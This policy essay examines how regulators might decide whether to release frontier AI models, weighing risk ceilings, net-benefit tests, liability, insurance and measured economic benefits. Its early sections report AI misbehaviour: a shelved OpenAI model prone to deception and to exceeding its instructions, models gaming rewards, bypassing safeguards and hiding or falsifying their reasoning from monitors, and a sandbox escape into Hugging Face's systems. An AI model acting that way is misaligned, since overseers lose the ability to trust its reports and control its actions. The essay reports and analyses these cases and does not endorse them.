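On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model fell short of the company's bar for safety. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it had done badly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to complete a task.

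OpenAI's published process gives no sign that the company weighed the model's benefits against these failings. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes layers of protection that include alignment, isolating the model, blocking dangerous requests, and monitoring. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short. The account mentions no step that lets a useful model pass with weaker evidence. It describes the general process, though, and executives may have discussed GPT-6.1's benefits privately.

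Benefits have more influence on who gets access. 日本時事新聞 describes programmes that give vetted cybersecurity experts and life scientists stronger capabilities than the public gets. OpenAI treats this restricted access as a safeguard because it keeps those capabilities away from attackers, but it also preserves some of the most valuable uses.

Some researchers saw no need to weigh the benefits against the risks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist in London, pointed out that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works partly because buyers can get a car with good brakes instead. OpenAI's customers also had an alternative, since the company had cleared GPT-6 Astra for release four weeks earlier. They lost only what GPT-6.1 would have added,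 so a net-benefit test might well have led to the same decision.

Baronchelli also noted that the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI therefore enforced a standard of behaviour without showing that the model exceeded any particular level of risk. Jackson and Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford who also welcomed the decision, objected to leaving such choices to the company.

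#### Employees' doubts about stronger models

The next release decisions may be harder. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates and reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

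The sources gave two main reasons. Models trained by trial and error to earn a reward are getting better at cheating to get it, including by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced ones have also hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

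Mills's sources are mostly anonymous, and the article doesn't show what share of employees agree with them. But the people closest to these models have reason to know about problems that outsiders can't see, and many would lose money if their employer stopped releasing its best work.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies, but as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that a research model OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. A risk limit that applied only to released models would not have covered it. Such a limit could also encourage companies to keep dangerous models for themselves, leaving the public with much of the risk but fewer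 of the benefits.

### Where the number comes from

Anyone who sets a limit above zero is making a judgment about benefits, even if they don't state it. With today's population of eight billion, Hendrycks and colleagues' example of 0.001% per century would allow 80,000 expected deaths a century, and Aaronson's 2% would allow 160 million expected deaths. Neither limit would be acceptable for a technology that had no benefits.

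The two figures also differ partly because of benefits. Aaronson accepts a higher risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers that could destroy it. If AI lowered those other risks by three percentage points and added two percentage points of its own, humanity would be safer overall, yet a 1% ceiling on AI risk would rule it out. A supporter of the ceiling could reply that only the net change in extinction risk should count. But a developer could then try to get a dangerous model approved by exaggerating its protective benefits, which is the problem the ceiling was meant to prevent.

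A regulator that copies a risk limit from elsewhere, perhaps to avoid judging AI's benefits, also copies a judgment about the benefits of some other activity. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that some looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. People accept the risk of driving because they want to get somewhere. When American nuclear regulators chose their limits, they compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

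The available limits also vary widely. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would permit a yearly chance of about 1 in 6 × 10²². No test of an AI model could show that its risk was that low. Somebody has to choose a limit for AI, and it is hard to choose one sensibly without considering what the technology is for.

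This objection weakens the claim that benefits are irrelevant, but not the case for fixing the limit in advance. Speed limits also take into account the value of getting places quickly, but a driver can't avoid a fine by arguing that the trip was important.

### Many models under one ceiling

A ceiling for each model doesn't limit the total risk from many models. Häggström warns that if Altman could accept a 2% risk of extinction for GPT-5, the same allowance would presumably apply to GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

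The total would grow more slowly if the risks overlapped, as when several models give criminals the same help. If the main uncertainty is whether a particular training method is safe, each uneventful release is some evidence that the next will be uneventful too. But newer models are more capable, so past releases may be a poor guide to their risk.

American regulators of commercial spaceflight dealt with a similar problem by combining their limits. They used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast during a launch. In 2016, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI regulator could likewise set one ceiling for the whole industry. If the limit were 1 in 10 million a year and 50 models carried separate risks, each could have an equal share of 1 in 500 million.

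Equal shares of the permitted risk would be simple but wasteful, because a model for designing medicines would get the same allowance as one for writing advertisements. The regulator would probably want to give more to the models that do the most good, so it would still have to compare their benefits. The total risk would stay fixed however large those benefits looked.

### Using a ceiling and a net-benefit test in turn

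A regulator can both limit risk and weigh it against benefits. Many industries use two risk thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable, and between the two, the operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could apply other tests in this middle range. A net-benefit test could be one of them.

The table shows how this might work for three invented models. The ceiling is a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and the risks shown are those that remain after safeguards.

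| Model | Yearly risk | Expected harm | Benefits after safeguard costs | Ceiling | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | $10bn | $20bn | Fails | $10bn |
| B | 1 in 20,000 | $0.5bn | $20bn | Passes | $19.5bn |
| C | 1 in 20,000 | $0.5bn | $0.2bn | Passes | −$0.3bn |

Only model B passes both tests. A ceiling alone would allow model C, which does more harm than good, and a net-benefit test alone would allow model A. Rejecting A costs society $10 billion a year if the estimates are right. Supporters of a ceiling accept that loss to protect against wrong estimates. If wishful thinking had led A's developer to estimate twice the true benefits, or if the developer had estimated half the true risk, A would have no net benefit to lose.

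Applying the ceiling first also saves work, because nobody needs to estimate the benefits of a model that exceeds it. Safety specialists could apply the ceiling, and a body with wider expertise could judge the benefits of the models that pass. But somebody still has to estimate each model's risk, which Koessler and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to using risk thresholds.

The regulator would also need a way to change the limit, since AI may prove more useful or more dangerous than expected. If a developer could ask for a higher limit whenever a promising model exceeded the current one, the limit would soon become another net-benefit test. Reviewing the limit on fixed dates, separately from any application to release a model, would make that less likely.

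## The view that nobody can do the sum in advance

A net-benefit test and a risk ceiling both require estimates before a model is released. Some people doubt that anyone can make these estimates well enough to justify blocking a model. They would allow release by default and address any harm afterwards, mainly through the courts.

### What an assessor cannot know

The argument comes from a dispute about economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) attacked the idea that a central authority could gather all the relevant facts and calculate the best use of a country's resources. He objected that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in pieces scattered among different people. A shipper can earn a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers, for example, but no ministry knows which ships have room this week. Shippers couldn't solve the problem by reporting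 everything they knew, because officials would have to turn the reports into statistics. The statistics would lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters.

Many of a frontier model's benefits depend on this kind of knowledge. A hospital clerk who spends every Friday matching two sets of records can find out in an afternoon whether a model can do the job. An official survey would lose that detail by grouping it under a category such as "administration".

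Nobody knows of other uses until people try the model. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst who opposes most advance regulation of AI, describes markets as "a discovery process" in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Expert forecasts are a poor substitute for trying the model. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of solar power. For over a decade, forecasters kept expecting its growth to level off while the industry grew by about 25% a year.

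An official also has a personal reason to be too cautious. If a model helps somebody attack a power grid, people will ask who approved it, but patients will never know if the official blocked a model that would have led to a drug they needed. A company that assesses its own model probably has the opposite bias.

Hayek's argument is weaker for risks than for benefits. He conceded that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge available. Whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen more infectious is largely a scientific question that a few specialists can investigate. They would find it harder to predict how many people might try.

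Hayek's alternative to planning was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know why. But the price of an AI subscription may not reflect the danger to people who never use the model. Winter and Bullock object similarly to leaving AI to the market, because it handles harm to outsiders badly. Anyone who wants to rely on many separate decisions therefore needs a way to make prices reflect that danger.

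### Permission by default

Thierer calls this approach "permissionless innovation". Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which would have developers prove a technology harmless before using it. Thierer would instead treat new technology as innocent until proven guilty. People learn to make products safer by using them and seeing how they fail, which they can't do if a rule prevents the experiment. Advance rules can also miss harms that nobody anticipated. When harm occurs, Thierer would rely on lawsuits, product recalls, consumer protection law and voluntary standards.

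Thierer has kept to this position as models have become more capable. In September 2026, he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their R Street Institute essay, *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*, warns that the bill would damage innovation, national security and freedom of speech.

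Thierer accepts that the strictest controls may be right in exceptional cases where the possible harm is irreversible or catastrophic, as with autonomous weapons. But he says critics of a technology must prove the risk with a proper cost-benefit analysis. This is awkward, because on this view nobody can do that calculation in advance. His position makes more sense as a rule for what to do when the calculation is inconclusive.

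In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the AI developer Stability AI, defends a similar rule for open-weight models. He thinks governments should restrict these models only on evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence, and that most of the evidence on catastrophic risk falls short of it. The businesses that adapt a model know best what their own applications need. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Those totals show how much experimentation open release allows, but not how many versions were useful. If the best models stay closed, Brooks warns, small businesses and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies."

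Brooks's claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity a year later. Brooks doesn't reject every kind of prior assessment, and says governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get outside evaluations before releasing a model and to document why they released it.

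### Releasing in stages to gather evidence

OpenAI (2024) made a milder claim in a comment to the US government on open model weights. It acknowledged that no laboratory can predict every way people will use or abuse a model, and concluded that developers should release capable models gradually and learn from what happens. Unlike Thierer, who would let release replace an assessment, OpenAI wanted release to provide some of the evidence for an assessment.

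In 2019, OpenAI worried that criminals might use GPT-2 to write phishing emails, so it released a small version first and published the full weights only after it had seen no significant misuse. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 through its own servers, partly because it could then change who had access. OpenAI and Microsoft later caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations, which they could not have done if the hackers had been running their own copies.

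OpenAI still wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks before releasing the most capable models, meaning those that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. It would have exempted cheaper models, because their risks seemed low and an assessment could use up much of a small developer's budget.

Developers can learn a lot from a staged release about things that happen often, but little about rare disasters. If one user in 100,000 tries to write phishing emails, a trial with a million users should produce about ten cases. But suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe or no chance at all. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that the model is dangerous falls only from 50% to 49.97%. The official would need about 3,000 such years to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the yearly risk was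 below 1 in 1,000. Most of the evidence on catastrophe has to come from laboratory tests and near misses, however slowly the developer releases the model.

### Making the developer pay

Without a prior assessment, something else has to stop developers from releasing dangerous models. Strict liability could do this because, as Shavell showed, people who must pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to consider whether an activity is worth doing at all. A developer would release a model only if it expected to earn more than it would pay in damages. No official would have to estimate what users gain, because the developer could judge that from what users were willing to pay.

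Let R be the developer's yearly profit before damages and U the benefit to everyone else. An accident has yearly probability p and causes harm L, and the developer can pay at most A before it goes bankrupt.

Society gains from the release if: R + U > pL

The developer gains from the release if: R > p × (L or A, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits, of which the developer keeps $4 billion, and the developer can pay at most $200 billion. The table shows what the developer would do about four possible accidents.

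| Yearly chance and cost of the accident | Expected harm | Expected damages paid | Developer's choice | Effect of release on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | Releases | $19bn better off |
| 1 in 5, $150bn | $30bn | $30bn | Withholds | $10bn worse off |
| 1 in 20, $200bn | $10bn | $10bn | Withholds | $10bn better off |
| 1 in 100, $10tn | $100bn | $2bn | Releases | $80bn worse off |

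Liability leads to the right decision for the $100 billion and $150 billion accidents. With the $200 billion accident, the developer withholds a worthwhile model, because it would pay for all the harm but keep only a fifth of the benefits. A government could make up the difference with a subsidy, but to set the amount it would have to estimate the benefits to users, which supporters of this approach wanted to avoid.

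If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the developer releases a model that does far more harm than good. It can lose at most the $200 billion it has, so it expects to pay only $2 billion a year. It would profit from releasing any model with a yearly risk below 1 in 50, however many people the catastrophe would kill.

Liability fails if the catastrophe leaves no court to award damages and nobody to claim them. The developer's owners would die in an extinction too, so they have some reason to be careful, but their lives are a tiny part of the loss. Even after a smaller catastrophe, victims might struggle to prove which company's model caused it.

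Even where liability works, the developer must estimate the chance of an accident before release, just as a regulator would. Unlike the regulator, the developer pays if the estimate is wrong, at least until it goes bankrupt.

### Whether insurers can fill the gap

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examined whether insurers could make developers more careful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Insurance would turn a possible future loss into a premium the developer pays every year. If the premium fell when the developer improved its safeguards, the developer would have an immediate reason to improve them. American Nuclear Insurers already works like this. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases its premiums partly on the results.

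Trout concludes that insurers could do most to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a developer's customers, but that governments would have to make the insurance compulsory. Existing policies exclude losses such as those from critical infrastructure failures. Insurers dislike new catastrophic risks with no record of past claims, and might refuse to cover them or charge annual premiums of more than 10% of the maximum payout.

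Trout recommends that the insurance requirement cover only catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialized insurer that the developers own jointly. This insurer would have a reason to fund safety research that benefits all of them, whereas a single developer might leave that research to its rivals. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because such an insurer would do little or nothing to reduce risk.

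Commercial insurers could seemingly cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In the example with the $10 trillion catastrophe, that coverage would raise the money available to victims from $200 billion to $220 billion, and expected payments from $2 billion to $2.2 billion a year, against $100 billion of expected harm. At 10% of the maximum payout, the premium would be $2 billion, or half the developer's profit.

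Trout was surprised to find that developers' inability to pay was not the main problem. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid $20 billion in damages, although many startups could not. Trout was more worried about the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not because a catastrophe would likely cost that much, and a $10 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt any of these companies.

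Trout accepts that nobody can buy commercial insurance against human extinction, but expects precautions against smaller disasters to help prevent extinction to the extent that they share causes. Insurers' record on rare disasters is mixed. They have priced nuclear accidents and pandemic deaths fairly well because they knew what kind of event to prepare for, but the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic surprised them. Trout points out that governments hadn't foreseen those events either.

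An insurer can't wait to learn about a risk from claims when the first claim might be $20 billion, so it has to estimate the danger before it agrees to cover the developer. If insurance is compulsory and the only specialized insurer refuses, the developer can't legally go ahead. Trout's proposal therefore keeps a prior assessment of harm, carried out by a company with its own money at stake, but drops the assessment of benefits, the part Hayek's argument weakens most.

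### When nobody can undo the release

Trial and error works only if people can stop after an error. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of bringing a net benefit of $20 billion a year and a 30% chance of causing a net loss of $80 billion a year through a steady stream of cyberattacks. People would learn which after a year of use, but the expected result for society in that first year is a net loss of $10 billion.

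If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model after a bad first year. Each later year then brings an average gain of $14 billion, and the expected total over ten years is a gain of $116 billion. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, and the expected total is a loss of $100 billion. The developer knows equally little about the model in both cases, but releasing it is worthwhile only if the developer can withdraw it.

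Publishing the weights also makes it harder to learn from a release. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that people who run a model on their own hardware are difficult or impossible to monitor. Hardware costs may slow the spread of the largest models. At the time, running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model required at least $200,000 worth of chips, but a personal computer could run a small model derived from DeepSeek's. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warns that without much better safety standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

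Supporters of open release can reply that withholding a model achieves little if an equivalent will soon be available. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions can delay public access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They would rather governments spent money on defences, such as securing hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and became important for defence even though anyone could download them.

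Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time to prepare. For the same reason, *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two.

The case against assessing a model in advance is convincing for benefits, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. It also reasonably supports releasing a model without a full assessment if the developer can withdraw it and pay for any harm it is likely to cause. But withdrawing the model isn't always enough, because nobody can recall a pathogen that someone has already made with its help.

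The case is weakest for the first open release of a model with new and dangerous abilities. The developer can't correct a mistake, and it may be unable to pay for the consequences. Thierer's exception for irreversible or catastrophic harm could cover such a release, and Brooks would accept outside testing before it. They would still disagree with more cautious people about how much evidence of danger should stop it. But a regulator could demand that evidence without asking the developer to predict the model's benefits.

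## How large the measured benefits are and how much one model adds

Economists can measure how much people benefit from existing models, even though nobody can list all of a new model's uses before its release. By the best available estimate, all chatbots together are worth well over $100 billion a year to Americans. A regulator deciding about one model needs to know how much people would lose without it, which is probably a few per cent of that total.

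### What people would want for giving up chatbots

Most people pay little or nothing for a chatbot, so a developer's sales are a poor measure of what the product is worth to its users. Economists try to measure consumer surplus, the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *What is Generative AI Worth?* by finding out how much money Americans would want to go without AI.

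The researchers surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, recruiting them online to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person, yes or no, whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. One person's answer doesn't reveal the smallest sum that person would accept, but the answers together show how the share who accept rises with the offer.

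The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, which amounts to this:

Share who accept p dollars = 1 / (1 + (m/p)^β)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises as the offer grows. To get the average willingness to accept, the researchers calculated the share of users who would refuse each offer from $0 to $500 and added up those shares.

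| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to accept, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2bn | $172.3bn |

The last row is the average multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. For 2026, $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 is $172.3 billion. The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, but the total doesn't depend on the median.

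The team's third survey put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the results. All of the growth since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly even though developers had kept releasing better models. A small fall in a survey of 2,000 people may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that each new release makes chatbots much more valuable to existing users.

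The researchers asked how much money people would accept to give up their chatbots, rather than how much they would pay to keep them, because the respondents already had access. This measure, called willingness to accept, usually gives a higher figure than willingness to pay. One reason is that income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. A student with $30 to spare each month can't offer $300 to keep a chatbot, but can turn down $300 to give it up. People also tend to mind losing something they have more than they would enjoy gaining it. The gap between the two measures is widest when there is no close substitute, because money is then a poor replacement for what people lose. Respondents had no close substitute because the survey took away every chatbot at once.

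The right measure for a justification test depends on the decision. If a regulator is considering withdrawing a model that people rely on, willingness to accept fits well. People don't yet have access to a model awaiting release, so willingness to pay seems more natural there, and it would probably give a smaller estimate of the benefit.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when real money is involved. Other features of the survey push the estimate down. The total leaves out users over 64, and a person who would go without AI for a month for $100 might want far more than $1,200 to do so for a year. The total also doesn't subtract harm that users may not notice. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee, describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised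 mathematics with GPT-4. They did better while they had it and might well have asked a high price to give it up, but they did 17% worse than other students once the researchers took it away.

### A total that rests on a minority of users

In March 2026, users wanted an average of $124.50 a month to give up chatbots, but half would have accepted $11.48 or less. If every user had valued chatbots at the median, the yearly surplus would have been $15.9 billion, less than a tenth of the published total of $172 billion. The half of users who valued chatbots least account for at most $8 billion of the published total.

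Most of the rest comes from people who value AI very highly. In the paper, 12% of respondents refused even $500. The researchers set their price at $500, so this group contributes $60 of the $124.50 average, or nearly half. The fitted curve gives such users even more weight: the published mean and median imply that it puts about 17% of users above $500, and that they would account for about 70% of the average.

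The result therefore depends heavily on the $500 maximum offer. On the same curve, the total would be about $90 billion with a limit of $200 and about $280 billion with a limit of $1,000. The larger figure is an extrapolation, since nobody received an offer above $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative, which is fair if the highest answers are sincere. A programmer who would lose clients without AI could reasonably refuse $500, but someone filling in a three-minute questionnaire could also refuse it without much thought.

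The survey found that regular users value AI much more than occasional users do, and that people who use it at work or for technical help value it more than those who don't. If a small group of professionals gets most of the benefit, restricted access for vetted experts, like OpenAI's, could preserve much of it.

### What has reached the wider economy

Chatbots also help people produce more at work, and some of that gain goes to employers and customers who never use AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI could raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain from making a task cheaper is proportional to the task's share of the economy. If a task makes up 1% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%, total factor productivity rises by 0.1%.

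The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four inputs side by side: the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect, the part of those tasks that would be profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced.

Acemoglu: 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% = 0.66% over ten years

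Aghion and Bunel: 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% = 6.8% over ten years

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplying the inputs together produces a roughly tenfold difference in the results. In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States', a gain of 0.66% is worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, and a gain of 6.8% is worth about $2 trillion.

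Acemoglu treats 0.66% as an upper bound because he expects AI to do less well at tasks whose answers are hard to check. But the cost savings in the formula come from trials of early chatbots, and models have improved greatly since. He also leaves out gains from better science because they may not arrive within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that if many of the gains come in years 10 to 15, the estimate is misleading even if literally correct.

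Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, do include scientific research, and find that it makes little difference by 2030. AI speeds up the thinking, but physical work such as running experiments still holds researchers back. They regard this result as a lower bound because their model leaves out some ways that better AI and faster research could reinforce each other.

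Their paper, which Anthropic's research institute published, sets out three scenarios in which AI raises US GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and their model omits catastrophic risk. A developer who quoted the 32% in a justification test would therefore be quoting a benefit that assumes no catastrophe occurs.

Other forecasts mostly fall between the extremes. Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 7% to world GDP over ten years, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* by the International Center for Law & Economics. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected predictions from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, above typical official and private forecasts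 of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

#### The dispute over the 2026 figures

US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth varies a lot, though, and growth over the year to that quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

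Economists disagree about how much of the recent growth AI has caused. Brynjolfsson argued in February that AI's productivity gains had become visible, because US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* countered that data-centre spending could explain much of the economic growth behind that figure, and noted that Brynjolfsson had co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

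Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March but thought the effect was much smaller. In July, as 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, Furman estimated that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, which would be worth around $150 billion a year. Furman also calculated that productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, so the latest year was no better than average. The same article quotes Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, who calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026 and finds no gain in it from AI.

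Government economists' views are closer to Mihov's than to Brynjolfsson's. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. The economists still expect large effects eventually. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP, compared industries and found that AI was associated with higher productivity. The result became less reliable when its economists changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

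These totals are surprisingly small next to the gains in trials on individual tasks. Imas reviews dozens of these trials in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Customer support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and programmers at three large companies completed 26% more tasks. There are exceptions, such as a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Any estimate that relies on people's own reports of the time they saved may therefore be unreliable.

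Imas attributes the gap to the slow tasks in a job, which hold up the rest. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that many US firms had adopted AI but few used it deeply, and that executives perceived larger gains than appeared in their firms' revenues.

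A regulator can't simply add the productivity gains to the consumer surplus. Almost half of the people in the March survey used AI at work, so some benefits may be counted twice. If a clerk refuses $200 to give up a chatbot because it saves hours of paperwork, those saved hours may also appear in GDP. It is safest to assume that the two totals overlap by an unknown amount. If Furman is right about productivity, the measured benefit to Americans so far is then between about $180 billion and $330 billion a year.

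### Which results in science and medicine count

Better medicine is probably the strongest justification for a dangerous technology, as Jones's figures on longer lives showed. But a result counts in favour of a frontier model only if a frontier model produced it, and several of the best-known results came from systems built for a single task.

The clearest medical evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Imas summarizes. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is usual, or by radiologists with AI support. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Between screenings, 82 cancers were diagnosed in the AI group, compared with 93 in the other group.

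The software in that trial reads mammograms and can't write a phishing email or help anyone make a pathogen. Hospitals could keep using it even if a government banned every frontier model. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is similarly narrow and could also stay in use. AFP reported in November 2026 that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people an extra day to prepare. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins and also has no wider abilities.

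These successes may even weaken the case for a general model. If a specialized system can read scans or predict storms as well as a frontier model could, the frontier model adds little in those fields and brings risks that the specialized system doesn't. Engineers now use general models to write the code for specialized systems, but the general model's contribution there is only the time it saves them.

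Some recent results do depend on general models. In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had outperformed generalist physicians on simulated cases. The system coordinates general-purpose language models, which ask questions and order tests as a doctor would. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

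Nobody treated a patient on the system's advice, so the study doesn't show whether those differences would carry over to real patients. If they did, the benefit could be enormous, but a correct diagnosis saves a life only when doctors have a treatment and give it in time. The study also doesn't show how much the newest model adds over earlier ones. To find out, researchers would have to run the same cases with last year's model and count how many more it got wrong.

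Anthropic reported another example the same month. Working with a company called Theorem, it had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check such proofs, so users need not trust Claude's reasoning. This kind of work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Most libraries are much simpler than an operating system, and the proofs cover only certain properties, so the seL4 figure can't be used to estimate the labor saved per library. Still, few software companies could have afforded to pay experts for this work, and no specialized system was available to do it.

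Frontier models also make it easier to find flaws in unprotected software, so part of this benefit offsets a danger they helped create. How much of the benefit counts depends on the baseline, as with Anthropic's safety work.

### How much of the benefit belongs to one model

Blocking one model would take away much less than the Stanford survey measured, because users would still have its predecessor and its rivals. The average respondent in March 2026 already used 2.6 AI products. About 81% used ChatGPT, 55% used Gemini and 19% used Claude, so many people could switch to another chatbot they already use.

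Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between users of different tools. People who used several tools didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one, after allowing for how often they used it. The researchers suggest the average user may find the tools largely interchangeable. Only a quarter of respondents had a paid subscription, and free versions often run on a weaker model than the developer's best. Much of the measured surplus may therefore come from models well behind the frontier.

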